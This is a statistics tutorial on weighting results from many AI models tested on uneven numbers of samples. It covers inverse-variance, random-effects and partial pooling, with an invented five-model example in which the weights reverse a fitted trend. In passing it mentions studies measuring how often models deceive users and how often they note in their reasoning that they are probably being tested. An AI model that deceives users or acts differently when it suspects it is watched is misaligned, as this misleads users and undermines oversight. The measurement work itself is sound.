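# How to weight results from many AI models tested on uneven numbers of samples

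## What it means to pool results from many AI models

Pooling means combining several separate estimates into one number or one fitted trend. Researchers do it whenever they draw a general claim from tests of many AI models, for instance that language models deceive their users in some percentage of cases, or that a behaviour becomes more common as models become more capable. Each model supplies one estimate, such as the share of test runs in which it showed the behaviour, and the researchers must decide how much weight to give each estimate. The weights may matter little if they tested every model about equally often, but when the numbers of runs are uneven, as they often are, the weights can change an average or even reverse a trend.

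In medicine, ecology and economics this kind of work goes by the name of meta-analysis. Its methods carry over with one substitution: a medical meta-analysis has one estimate per clinical trial, and a study of AI has one per model. ("Model" alone means an AI model here. An equation that a researcher fits to data is a "statistical model".)

### Why some models get more samples than others

A sample is one scored run or answer from a model. In experiments with people, a sample is one participant exposed to the model. The number of samples for a model is n.

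The most obvious reason for n to differ is money. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, note that a single task in some benchmarks can use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, calculates that a test suite of 200 tasks, with 1,000 questions per task and five repetitions per question, requires a million calls to each model. A researcher on a fixed budget who tests both cheap and expensive models will tend to run the expensive ones on fewer samples.

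Access also affects how many samples researchers can collect from each model. A developer may cap the number of requests or retire a model halfway through a study, and some measurements need material that outsiders do not get. For example, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, measured how often models remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, but could do so only for the models whose reasoning they could consistently read.

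Runs can also fail, and about 6% of samples in the same project never completed. Such failures do little harm if they are unrelated to what the model was doing. More than 95% of the errors that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded came from external infrastructure, and they came in bursts, probably before the model had produced any output. Crashes triggered by a particular kind of action would be more serious, because they would distort the measured rate as well as lower n.

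Finally, researchers vary n on purpose. Järviniemi and colleagues sampled some combinations of model and test environment more than others to minimize expected uncertainty within their budget. Pilditch's software, optstop, automates a similar idea by sampling until the 97% credible interval is narrower than a width the user has set. This interval contains the true value with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. Across nine validation settings of about 2,000 planned trials each, the rule cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by 0.6 percentage points on average.

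Such rules also affect pooling. Pilditch found that scores near the bottom or top of the scale needed fewer trials than scores in the middle, where outcomes vary most. Below 1%, the software requires more trials again, since a rare success may not have appeared yet. The number of samples therefore depends on the result. Adding up all the samples from such a study gives most of the weight to models with middling rates, only because their rates took more samples to estimate.

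### Sampling variance and between-model variance

The model-level estimate is the single number measured for one model. For a behaviour that either occurs or does not, it is the observed rate p, the count divided by n. A second round of testing would give a slightly different p. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and its square is the sampling variance. For independent samples:

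sampling variance = p(1 − p)/n

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The variance is inversely proportional to n, but the standard error is inversely proportional only to the square root of n, so halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives these formulas for evaluations of language models. When it came out, most published scores on question-and-answer tests had no error bars.

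The word "independent" carries a good deal of weight in that definition. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. A model that misreads one passage will probably get several of its questions wrong together, and those questions then carry less information than the same number of questions about separate passages. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions i and j that belong to the same cluster, here the same passage:

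clustered variance = usual variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The extra term is close to zero if scores within a passage are unrelated, while each passage counts as a single observation if its scores are identical. On Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error for DROP was 1.34 points, 3.05 times the usual standard error of 0.44. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks the same school mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test. The effective number of questions falls with the square of this ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

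Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated clustered tests and got average ratios between 1.4 and 2.1. The ratios were largest where clusters were bigger and their questions more alike. The correction is now routine enough to come in ready-made software such as *evalci* (2026). According to the software's description, "every routine it implements is decades old".

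Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster. Miller splits the variance of a score into one part from the choice of questions and another from the randomness of each answer. Averaging repeated answers to the same question reduces only the second part. In Miller's illustration, where the chance of a correct answer runs evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between answers to one question is 1/6. With those variances, 20 answers to each of 50 questions give about as much information as single answers to 136 different questions. A results table that lists n = 1,000 for this model therefore overstates its information about sevenfold, and a weighting scheme that uses n directly repeats the error.

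Between-model variance, written τ² (tau squared), is the variance of the models' true rates, meaning the rates a researcher would measure with unlimited samples. These rates differ because developers build and train their models differently. If the researcher fits a trend against capability, τ² is the variance that remains around the trend. Testing a model on more samples reduces that model's sampling variance but doesn't change τ². Most disputes over weights come from the tension between these two variances. Sampling variance is a reason to trust a thinly tested model less, while between-model variance is a reason not to rely too heavily on a thoroughly tested one, since it is still only one model.

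### Where the methods come from

Much of the early work on combining estimates of unequal precision was agricultural. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) traces the modern methods to Karl Pearson's 1904 study of typhoid inoculation and Ronald Fisher's fertiliser experiments at Rothamsted, an English research station. William Cochran joined Rothamsted in 1934, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). *Problems arising in the analysis of a series of similar experiments* (Cochran, 1937) and *The analysis of groups of experiments* (Yates and Cochran, 1938) dealt with sets of similar trials, such as the same treatments at several places or in several years. In *The combination of estimates from different experiments*, Cochran (1954) noted that the plain average is the easiest choice, but that an investigator whose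 experiments differ in size or precision may wonder whether to weight them. In 1986, Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published "Meta-analysis in clinical trials", which gave a simple way to estimate the variance between trials and include it in the weights. Medical statisticians use this procedure more than any other, according to *A re-evaluation of the ‘quantile approximation method’ for random effects meta-analysis*. The University of Georgia's *Statistical models*, a teaching module for ecologists, keeps it mainly for illustration because newer estimators usually perform better.

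### The weighting schemes, worked on two models

Suppose model A showed some behaviour in 300 of 1,000 samples and model B showed it in 5 of 50. The model-level estimates are 30% and 10%. By the formula above, the sampling variance is 0.00021 for A and 0.0018 for B, which gives standard errors of 1.4 and 4.2 percentage points.

Four of the schemes are weighted averages. With yᵢ for the estimate from model i and wᵢ for its weight:

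pooled estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

They differ only in wᵢ. In the table, vᵢ is the sampling variance of model i, and τ is set to 10 percentage points, so τ² = 0.01.

| Scheme | Weight wᵢ | Share of A | Share of B | Pooled rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 2.2 points |
| Sample pooling | nᵢ | 95.2% | 4.8% | 29.0% | 1.4 points |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 1/vᵢ | 89.6% | 10.4% | 27.9% | 1.4 points |
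| Random-effects weighting | 1/(vᵢ + τ²) | 53.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 7.4 points |

**Equal weighting** assumes that every model is of equal interest, but nothing about how their true rates relate to each other. The resulting average is noisy because B's imprecise 10% gets half the weight. If B had shown the behaviour in 7 samples instead of 5, the average would have risen by two points.

**Sample pooling** combines all 1,050 samples and counts the 305 in which the behaviour occurred. This assumes that it does not matter which model a sample came from, either because the models share one rate or because the proportion of samples from each model matches a mix the researcher cares about. The University of Georgia module mentions a more limited use of the same arithmetic, weighting studies by sample size when they report no variances.

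**Inverse-variance weighting** gives the smallest possible standard error of any weighted average of independent estimates, provided that the variances are right. The usual interpretation of the result relies on the strict assumption that all the models share one true rate and their results differ only because of sampling noise. That is hard to believe for models A and B, because their rates are 20 points apart and the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points.

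Like sample pooling, this scheme gives more weight to a model with a larger n, but the two results differ because each weight here also depends on the estimate it is applied to. The quantity p(1 − p) is smaller at 10% than at 30%, so each of B's samples gets more than twice the weight of one of A's. If the analyst had used a single shared rate to calculate both variances, the weights would have been proportional to n and the result would again have been 29.0%. With separate rates, a model that happens to show few cases looks more precise than it is, and a model with no cases gets a sampling variance of zero and an infinite weight.

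**Random-effects weighting** assumes that true rates vary between models, usually following a normal distribution with variance τ², instead of assuming a single true rate. Analysts normally estimate τ² from the scatter of the results rather than fixing it in advance. When τ is zero, the scheme is the same as inverse-variance weighting and gives a pooled rate of 27.9%. The pooled rate falls to 25.7% when τ is 2 points, 22.3% at 5 points and 20.2% at 20 points, which is nearly the equal-weight answer. When the models differ far more than sampling noise can explain, there is little reason to give more weight to the one with more data.

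This assumes that the tested models are a fair sample of some wider population, and that a model's true rate is unrelated to how precisely the researchers measured it. A stopping rule like Pilditch's can violate the second assumption. The number of models also matters. According to the University of Georgia module, estimates of τ² become unreliable with fewer than about eight studies, and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow with fewer than about 20. The example has only two models, which is too few to estimate τ, so it works only because τ is given.

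**Partial pooling** answers a slightly different need. It produces an improved estimate for each model in place of one number for all of them, by moving each rate some way towards the pooled mean M:

new estimate = yᵢ + λᵢ(M − yᵢ), where λᵢ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + τ²)

The fraction λᵢ is the share of a model's total variance that is sampling noise. For B it is 0.0018/0.0118, or about 15%, so B's estimate moves 15% of the way from 10% to 20.7% and ends at 11.6%. For A it is 2%, so A's estimate moves only from 30% to 29.8%. This relies on the random-effects assumption, which in practice means that the other models must be similar enough to B for their rates to be evidence about B's.

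A hierarchical statistical model pools results at several levels at once (answers within questions, questions within tests, and models within families) and estimates a separate variance for each level. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for AI evaluations because "flat" statistical models, which ignore the levels, tend to exaggerate effects and produce overconfident conclusions. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* provides some evidence for this advice from a benchmark in which AI models act as agents. Its hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters at random. It also reports that hierarchical methods are still rarely used in AI evaluation.

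Partial pooling requires more decisions from the analyst, who has to choose the groups and the shape of each distribution. If the analyst chooses badly, and model B is unusually safe or unusually dangerous but has only 50 samples, partial pooling makes B look more ordinary than it is.

### "Fixed effect" and "random effect"

Papers rarely use the names in the table consistently. In meta-analysis, inverse-variance weighting usually goes with the "fixed-effect" statistical model, but the singular and plural forms of that name can mean different things. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, guidance for systematic reviewers, uses the singular "fixed-effect" when assuming one common true effect and the plural "fixed-effects" when assuming that the true effects are different and unrelated. *Scoping Reviews, Systematic Reviews, and Meta-Analysis*, a guide for veterinary researchers, credits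 the distinction to Rice and colleagues, who proposed "common effect" as a clearer name for the singular version.

The arithmetic is the same under both readings, but the answer means something different. Under the plural reading, the 27.9% for A and B is an average of two different rates, so it no longer depends on the implausible assumption that they share one. A gets nine tenths of the weight because its rate was measured more precisely. This average is legitimate, but it is hard to think of a question about AI models that it would answer.

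The terms "fixed effects" and "random effects" have other meanings in other fields. In economics, a "fixed effects" model gives each unit, such as a firm or a country, its own baseline and allows the baselines to be correlated with the explanatory variables, while a "random effects" model assumes that they are not. Biostatisticians often call the population average the fixed effect and each patient's departure from it the random effect. In AI evaluation, Mandujano Reyes treats the model as a fixed effect, because the aim is to compare those particular models, and the questions as random effects, because they represent a larger set of possible questions. Random-effects weighting across models instead treats the models as random. If a paper reports "random effects" without further detail, readers therefore have to check the equation to see whether the questions or the models are random.

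### Which number is right depends on the question

An estimand is the exact quantity that a researcher wants a pooled number to estimate. The four pooled rates for A and B range from 20.0% to 29.0% mostly because they have different estimands, with little of the gap due to error.

The relevant estimate for the average model is 20.0% or 20.7%, depending on which models the question covers. If it covers only A and B, equal weighting estimates their average, whatever the sample sizes. If A and B represent a larger population of models, random-effects weighting is the natural choice, and its standard error of 7.4 points is appropriately large because two models provide little evidence about a population. However, a set of AI models may not be a random sample of any population, which matters more for broader claims. Researchers pick models that are prominent, affordable and available, and several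 may come from one developer.

The rate for the average sample is 29.0%. Users would meet the behaviour at that rate if A handled 95% of real conversations and B the rest, but the sample sizes of 1,000 and 50 reflect a research budget rather than real traffic. If each model handled half of the conversations, users would meet the behaviour 20% of the time. A researcher who cares about exposure and knows the traffic should weight by traffic instead of n.

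The remaining possibility is that all the models share a single rate, in which case sample pooling and inverse-variance weighting are the efficient methods. This could hold for one model tested on two different days, or for the same model offered through two services, but it describes A and B poorly. The University of Georgia module advises against choosing the statistical model by testing whether the rates differ significantly, because with few studies such tests often miss real differences and leave the analyst overconfident. It is better to base the choice on what is known about the studies. For models from different developers, with different sizes and training, it is sensible to start by assuming that the true rates differ.

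The same issue arises with the questions in a test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates 22 models on three benchmarks. It separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. The two require different calculations of uncertainty. NIST's short account of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark without differing significantly in general. A study that reports a pooled rate therefore needs to specify both the models and the questions it averages over, and it may specify only one of them clearly.

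This applies to trends as well as averages. A meta-regression fits a line relating the models' estimates to a feature such as capability. Each model is one point, and its weight sets how strongly it affects the slope. A few heavily sampled models that run against the trend can turn a rising line into a falling one.

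## A worked example in which the weights reverse a trend

This example uses invented data. A researcher wants to know whether an unwanted behaviour becomes more common as models become more capable, and has five models with capability scores from 1 to 5. The budget allowed 1,000 samples for each of the three middle models, but only 50 for each of the least and most capable. Models 1 and 2 have the same counts as models B and A above, respectively.

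| Model (= capability) | Behaviour shown | Rate | Sampling variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 50 | 10% | 18.0 | 4.2 points |
| 2 | 300 of 1,000 | 30% | 2.1 | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 250 of 1,000 | 25% | 1.9 | 1.4 points |
| 4 | 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 20 of 50 | 40% | 48.0 | 6.9 points |

The variances here are in squared percentage points, so model B's 0.0018 becomes 18.

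The rate rises from 10% for the least capable model to 40% for the most capable, but it falls steadily from 30% to 20% across the three models in between. The direction of the fitted line depends on whether the models at the ends or the ones in the middle get more weight.

### Four slopes from the same five rates

An ordinary regression line minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. In a weighted regression, the analyst multiplies each squared distance by a weight first, so the line passes closer to the heavily weighted points. With x for capability, y for the rate, and x̄ and ȳ for their weighted means:

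slope = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Under equal weighting, every wᵢ is 1 and the means are x̄ = 3 and ȳ = 25. The numerator is (−2)(−15) + (−1)(5) + (0)(0) + (1)(−5) + (2)(15) = 50 and the denominator is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the slope is +5.0 percentage points per unit of capability. Its standard error comes from the scatter around the line. The fitted rates are 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, and the observed rates differ from these by −5, +10, 0, −10 and +5. The squared residuals sum to 250. Fitting a slope and an intercept to five points leaves 3 degrees of freedom, so the residual variance is 250/3 = 83.3 and the standard error is √(83.3/10) = 2.9.

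For sample pooling, the weights are 50, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 50. The means stay at 3 and 25 because the weights are symmetrical. The numerator becomes 1,500 − 5,000 + 0 − 5,000 + 1,500 = −7,000 and the denominator becomes 200 + 1,000 + 0 + 1,000 + 200 = 2,400, so the slope is −2.9.

Inverse-variance weighting gives weights of 1/18, 1/2.1 and so on, or 0.056, 0.476, 0.533, 0.625 and 0.021. The means move slightly, to 3.05 and 24.3. The numerator is −3.16 and the denominator is 1.403, so the slope is −2.2. The standard error in this scheme depends only on the weights and the capabilities, and is 1/√1.403 = 0.84. The slope is therefore 2.7 standard errors below zero, with a p-value of about 0.008. A researcher who stopped here would report that the behaviour becomes significantly rarer as capability increases.

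Random-effects weighting also needs the between-model variance τ², which is 45.5 for these data when estimated by the usual method, explained below. The slope's numerator is then 0.574 and its denominator 0.147, so the slope is +3.9, with a standard error of 1/√0.147 = 2.6.

| Scheme | Share of weight, models 1 to 5 | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20% | +5.0 | 2.9 |
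| Sample pooling | 2 / 32 / 32 / 32 / 2% | −2.9 | 0.87 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 3 / 28 / 31 / 37 / 1% | −2.2 | 0.84 |
| Random-effects weighting | 18 / 23 / 24 / 24 / 12% | +3.9 | 2.6 |

The standard error for sample pooling, like the one for inverse-variance weighting, counts sampling noise only.

### Why the slope changes sign

With symmetrical weights, the slope is an average of two comparisons. The models at the ends differ by 30 points over four units of capability, or +7.5 per unit. Models 2 and 4 differ by −10 points over two units, or −5 per unit. Model 3 is at the mean capability, so it has no effect on the slope.

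Under equal weighting, the comparison between the end models counts for 80% of the slope and the comparison between the middle models for 20%, so the slope is 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 5 = +5.0. The end models count for more because models farther apart in capability give a better measure of the slope. Sample pooling cuts their share to one sixth, which makes the slope 7.5/6 − 5 × 5/6 = −2.9. The sign changes when each middle model weighs six times as much as each end model, so sample pooling would have produced a slope of exactly zero if the researcher had drawn 300 samples from each middle model instead of 1,000 and found the same rates.

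Statisticians call a point's potential to pull the line towards itself its leverage. For a weighted line, the leverage of model i is

hᵢ = wᵢ × [1/Σw + (xᵢ − x̄)²/Σ w(x − x̄)²]

The leverage of model i is how many points its fitted rate moves when its observed rate moves by one point. The five leverages always add up to two, the number of quantities that define the line. Model 5 has a leverage of 0.60 under equal weighting, 0.07 under inverse-variance weighting and 0.44 under random-effects weighting. Model 4 has leverages of 0.30, 0.77 and 0.41 under the same three schemes.

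Wainstein and Hazlett (2026), in *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables*, describe a weighted regression as a regression on a sample whose composition the weights have altered. In these terms, inverse-variance weighting replaces the five models with a sample that contains 1.8 copies of model 4 and 0.06 of model 5. The three large models receive about 96% of the weight but cover only the middle half of the capability range. The fitted line is mostly determined by the differences among those three, and it fits poorly when extended to the ends of the range. It predicts 29% for model 1, which showed the behaviour in 10% of samples, and 20% for model 5, which showed it in 40%.

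### Measuring the leftover scatter

Sampling noise alone can't explain misses of that size. The standard check is Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared residuals after dividing each one by its sampling variance:

Q = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/vᵢ

where ŷᵢ is the rate on the inverse-variance line. If all five true rates lay exactly on a straight line, Q would average 3, the number of degrees of freedom, and would exceed 7.8 only one time in twenty. For these data the five terms are 19.8, 5.5, 0.2, 2.8 and 8.4, so Q is 36.7. Over three quarters of it comes from the two small models, even though their large sampling variances reduce their terms. The true rates must therefore vary around the line.

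The method of moments turns this excess into an estimate of τ². It asks which τ² would make the observed Q equal to its expected value. Jackson, Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for calculating confidence and credible intervals for the residual between-study variance*, give the general formula in matrix form. For a single line with inverse-variance weights, it reduces to

τ² = (Q − df)/Σ wᵢ(1 − hᵢ)

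where df is the number of degrees of freedom. The denominator is the amount by which Q rises, on average, for each unit of τ². Here it is 0.741, so τ² = (36.7 − 3)/0.741 = 45.5 and τ is about 6.7 percentage points. If the formula gives a negative number, analysts set τ² to zero.

Adding 45.5 to every variance raises model 4's from 1.6 to 47.1 and model 1's from 18.0 to 63.5, so model 4's weight falls from eleven times model 1's to 1.3 times. Similarly, for any model with a rate near 25%, raising n from 50 to 1,000 cuts the sampling variance by a factor of 20 but the total variance only from 83 to 47. A model tested on 1,000 samples should therefore get about 1.75 times the weight of one tested on 50, rather than 20 times.

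### The significant negative slope depends on ignoring τ²

The standard error of 0.84 is correct only if τ² is zero, and a Q of 36.7 is strong evidence that it isn't. A quick fix is to keep the weights and multiply the standard error by √(Q/df). This treats all the sampling variances as too small by the same factor, here 36.7/3 = 12.2. The square root of 12.2 is 3.5, so the standard error grows from 0.84 to about 3.0. The slope is still −2.2, but it is now less than one standard error from zero.

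General-purpose programs for weighted regression usually rescale the standard error in this way by default, so an analyst may not notice the step. A meta-analysis program set to ignore τ² does not rescale it. Two analysts could therefore use the same weights and get the same slope, but one would report a significant decline and the other no clear trend. Jackson, Turner and colleagues note that analysts need to undo the rescaling when they use ordinary regression software for a meta-regression that assumes τ² is zero. They call that assumption generally implausible.

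Rescaling also leaves the weights unchanged, which makes them inefficient if τ² is large. Each of these slopes equals Σ cᵢyᵢ, where the coefficients cᵢ depend on the weights and capabilities. If we treat the weights as fixed, the true variance of the slope is Σ cᵢ²(vᵢ + τ²). The next table applies this formula to each scheme, first with a true τ of zero and then with a true τ of 6.7 points.

| Scheme | True standard error if τ = 0 | True standard error if τ = 6.7 |
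|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Sample pooling | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Random-effects weighting with the correct τ | 0.8 | 2.6 |

With no between-model variance, inverse-variance weighting is about twice as precise as equal weighting. The two are equally precise at a τ of about 3 points. At a τ of 6.7 points, inverse-variance weighting is much less precise than equal weighting, and its true standard error of 3.9 is more than four times the 0.84 that the analyst would report. Equal weighting is then almost as precise as the best possible scheme.

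The first column also estimates the slope of the best equal-weight line through the true rates of these five models alone. Testing more models would give no information about that slope, so τ² does not belong in its standard error. The estimate is +5.0 with a standard error of 1.6, which gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 8.2. The line through these five models' true rates therefore almost certainly slopes upwards, but the data provide very little evidence about whether the behaviour rises with capability in models generally.

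### Why five models cannot pin down τ²

The random-effects slope of +3.9 has a standard error of 2.6, which gives a 95% interval of −1.2 to 9.0. This interval is still too narrow, because the calculation treats the estimated τ² of 45.5 as known.

A common remedy is the Knapp–Hartung correction, which Hartung and Knapp and, independently, Sidik and Jonkman proposed. The analyst first checks how large the residuals are compared with what the random-effects weights imply:

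q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/df

A value of 1 means the scatter matches the assumed variances. The correction multiplies the standard error by √q and replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has wider tails when there are few degrees of freedom. For the five models, q is 4.70/3 = 1.57, so the standard error rises from 2.6 to 3.3. With 3 degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval also rises from 1.96 to 3.18. The new interval, −6.5 to 14.3, is about twice as wide as the old one.

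IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, found that this correction considerably outperformed the standard DerSimonian–Laird method. But it works less well when sample sizes are uneven. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, simulated 10,000 meta-analyses for each combination of settings, with 2 to 11 trials in each meta-analysis. The corrected intervals worked well for trials of equal size. When some trials were ten times larger than the rest, the intervals missed the true value more often than the intended 5%, especially when there were few trials.

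Part of the reason is that q can be small by chance, and the correction then shrinks the standard error. Röver and colleagues give a real example with three studies of a genetic variant in childhood arthritis, where q was 0.31 and the correction cut the standard error almost by half. They recommend a modified version that keeps q at 1 or above. With this version, the interval for the arthritis studies included zero, whereas the ordinary corrected interval did not. The modified version is very conservative with only two or three studies, but its error rates never rose far above 5%. It changes nothing in the five-model example, where q is already above 1. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, consider the correction a suitable replacement for the standard method, but advise analysts to also report conventional results as a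 check.

No correction can recover τ² itself from so few models. Other reasonable estimators give different answers. The Paule–Mandel method looks for the τ² at which the following version of Q equals its degrees of freedom, refitting the line for each candidate value:

Q(τ²) = Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/(vᵢ + τ²)

It gives a τ of about 8.7 points, compared with 6.7 from the method of moments. The Q-profile method uses the same function to compute a confidence interval. Q(τ²) falls as τ² grows, and the interval contains every τ² for which Q(τ²) lies in the central 95% of its expected distribution, which is between 0.22 and 9.35 for 3 degrees of freedom. For the five models, the 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 4.4 to 34 points.

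Jackson, Turner and colleagues suggest at least ten studies for a meta-regression with one explanatory variable, though even ten leave a lot of uncertainty. One of their examples has 16 trials of paracetamol after wisdom tooth removal, with dose as the explanatory variable. Four estimates of τ² ranged from 0.083 to 0.261 on the scale of that analysis, and the Q-profile interval ran from 0.002 to 1.487. They narrowed the interval to 0.011–0.495 by adding a prior distribution based on what earlier meta-analyses had found about τ². An analyst of AI models could do the same with earlier studies of similar behaviours, but *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* warns that the choice of prior can strongly affect the interval when there are few studies.

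Despite the uncertainty about τ², the slope of the five-model line is positive but not significant for every plausible τ. It is negative only if τ is below about 1.8 points, which is far outside the interval for τ. At the interval's lower end, 4.4 points, the slope is +2.9 with a standard error of 2.0. At the upper end, it is +4.9 with a standard error of 11. A researcher could therefore report that the best estimate is a rise but that the data are also compatible with a fall.

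### The same problem in economics and political science

Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of regression for decades because they often compare countries, states or industries using survey averages. The outcome for each group is an estimate with its own standard error, like a model's measured rate. For a long time, the usual advice was to weight each group by its size or by the inverse of its sampling variance.

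The economist William Dickens (1985), in *Error Components in Grouped Data*, objected that the members of a group have more in common than the variables an analyst has recorded. The residents of one state share laws, employers and weather, for instance. Their individual errors are therefore correlated, and the error of the group average has two parts:

variance of group error = shared variance + individual variance/n

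Only the second part shrinks with n. In large groups it almost vanishes, leaving the groups with nearly equal variances despite their different sizes. Weighting by n then creates the unequal variances it was supposed to remove. The variance has the same structure as τ² + vᵢ, with states in place of models and residents in place of samples. Dickens gave two examples and suggested that the problem affects most non-experimental uses of weighting in economics. The working paper's subtitle, "Why It's Never Worth Weighting", became "Is It Ever Worth Weighting?" in the published version (1990). The later subtitle fits the argument better, since Dickens also proposed a test for shared errors and an efficient set of weights for cases where equal weighting wastes information.

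Lewis and Linzer (2005), in *Estimating Regression Models in Which the Dependent Variable Is Based on Estimates*, measured how large the sampling noise has to be before inverse-variance weighting works better than equal weighting. They simulated data sets of 30 observations with a true slope of 1, and varied the share of the total error variance that came from sampling (from 10% to 100%), how much the sampling variances differed between observations, and how strongly those variances were correlated with the explanatory variable. For each combination, they simulated 80,000 data sets and fitted the line to each one with equal weights, with inverse-variance weights, and with two versions of what amounts to random-effects weighting.

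One setting looked favourable to inverse-variance weighting. Sampling noise made up 70% of the error variance, and the largest sampling variance in a data set was on average about 200 times the smallest. (In the five-model example the ratio is 30.)

| Method | True error of the slope | Average reported standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting, usual standard errors | 0.211 | 0.188 | 1.12 |
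| Equal weighting, Efron standard errors | 0.211 | 0.214 | 0.98 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 0.228 | 0.158 | 1.44 |
| Random-effects weighting, known sampling variances | 0.189 | 0.174 | 1.09 |

Even here, inverse-variance weighting was less precise than equal weighting, and its reported standard errors were much too small, so its estimates looked more reliable than they were. Random-effects weighting was about 10% more precise than equal weighting. All the methods were right on average, with a mean slope of 1.00. The Efron standard errors in the second row come from a correction that allows the error variance to differ between observations. Lewis and Linzer recommend this correction for small samples.

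Across all the settings with very uneven sampling variances, equal weighting beat inverse-variance weighting until sampling noise made up about 80% of the error variance. With 500 observations instead of 30, that threshold rose to about 90%. When sampling noise was a small share of the error variance, inverse-variance weighting had roughly twice the error of equal weighting. When the sampling variances were all similar, the choice of weights hardly affected precision.

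Lewis and Linzer also offer a rough way to place a real data set on this scale. The analyst divides the average sampling variance by the total variance of the outcomes, then compares the result with the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained. For the five models, the average sampling variance is 14.3 and the variance of the five rates is 125, so sampling noise accounts for 11% of the variation. The equal-weight line leaves 50% unexplained, so sampling noise is about 23% of the unexplained part. The threshold depends on the design, and for these five models it is nearer 60% than 80%, but 23% is well below both.

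In Lewis and Linzer's example with real data, the conclusion depended on the weights. Jeffrey Cohen had argued in 2004 that citizens of poorer countries judge their leaders more by the recent state of the economy, and citizens of rich democracies more by its prospects. Lewis and Linzer first measured, in each of 41 countries, how strongly opinions of the current economy predicted approval of the leader. They then regressed these 41 estimates on national income. Inverse-variance weighting gave a statistically significant coefficient of −0.146 (standard error 0.070), with the opposite sign to Cohen's prediction. Equal weighting gave −0.078 (0.074) and random-effects weighting −0.098 (0.075), and neither was significant. The average sampling variance was 0.023 and the variance between countries 0.055, so sampling noise made up about 42% of the variation. (Their text gives 58%, which seems to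 be the remainder.) They concluded that the significant result was misleading.

The simulations don't cover every case. They used 30 or more observations, but comparisons of AI models often have fewer. The simulated sampling errors were also unrelated to the true outcomes, which isn't true when a sample's size depends on its result.

### When weighting is worth it

Sampling noise sometimes dominates, and then equal weighting wastes data. Suppose the true rates of some closely related models stay within about 2 points of a common line, so that τ is 2 points. For a rate of 25%, the sampling variance equals τ² at about 470 samples. With fewer samples than that, most of the uncertainty about a model's position comes from sampling noise, and a model with 400 samples should get much more weight than one with 40. If τ is 6.7 points, the two variances are equal at only about 41 samples. The appropriate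 weights therefore depend on how n compares with p(1 − p)/τ², and the ratio between the largest and smallest n is a poor guide without that comparison.

Gardner (2023), writing for users of the statistics program Stata, simulates data for which weighting by sample size is exactly right. The groups have between 1 and 100 members, and the only random error is individual noise divided by the square root of the group size. Once the regression accounts for each group's baseline, no shared error remains to make the weights inefficient. Gardner also cites a warning from Gary Solon, Steven Haider and Jeffrey Wooldridge that weighting can increase standard errors if the errors are correlated within groups.

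That warning comes from *What Are We Weighting For?* (2015), which separates the reasons for weighting that practitioners tend to treat as one. Jed Friedman summarizes the argument in the World Bank's *Tools of the trade*. The first reason is to make estimates more precise, but the three economists cite an earlier analysis by Lee and Solon in which weighting made them less precise, for the reason Dickens had given. They recommend testing whether the error variances differ before weighting for this purpose, and using standard errors that remain valid if the variances differ.

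The second reason is to correct for a sample whose selection depended on the outcome. If researchers had picked some models for testing because they had misbehaved, the right weights would be the inverse of each model's chance of selection, which is unrelated to n. The third is to estimate an average effect when the effect differs between groups. For example, capability might raise the rate in one family of models and lower it in another. Weighting each family by its share of all models can give the wrong average slope if capability varies more within one family than within the other. Solon, Haider and Wooldridge suggest estimating the separate slopes instead of relying on weights to average them correctly.

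Population weights are meant to describe people rather than to improve precision. According to Econlib (2016), Dickens said in conversation that the paper had addressed a different rationale and that population weights might be entirely suitable for comparing countries. Weighting models by their real traffic has a similar justification.

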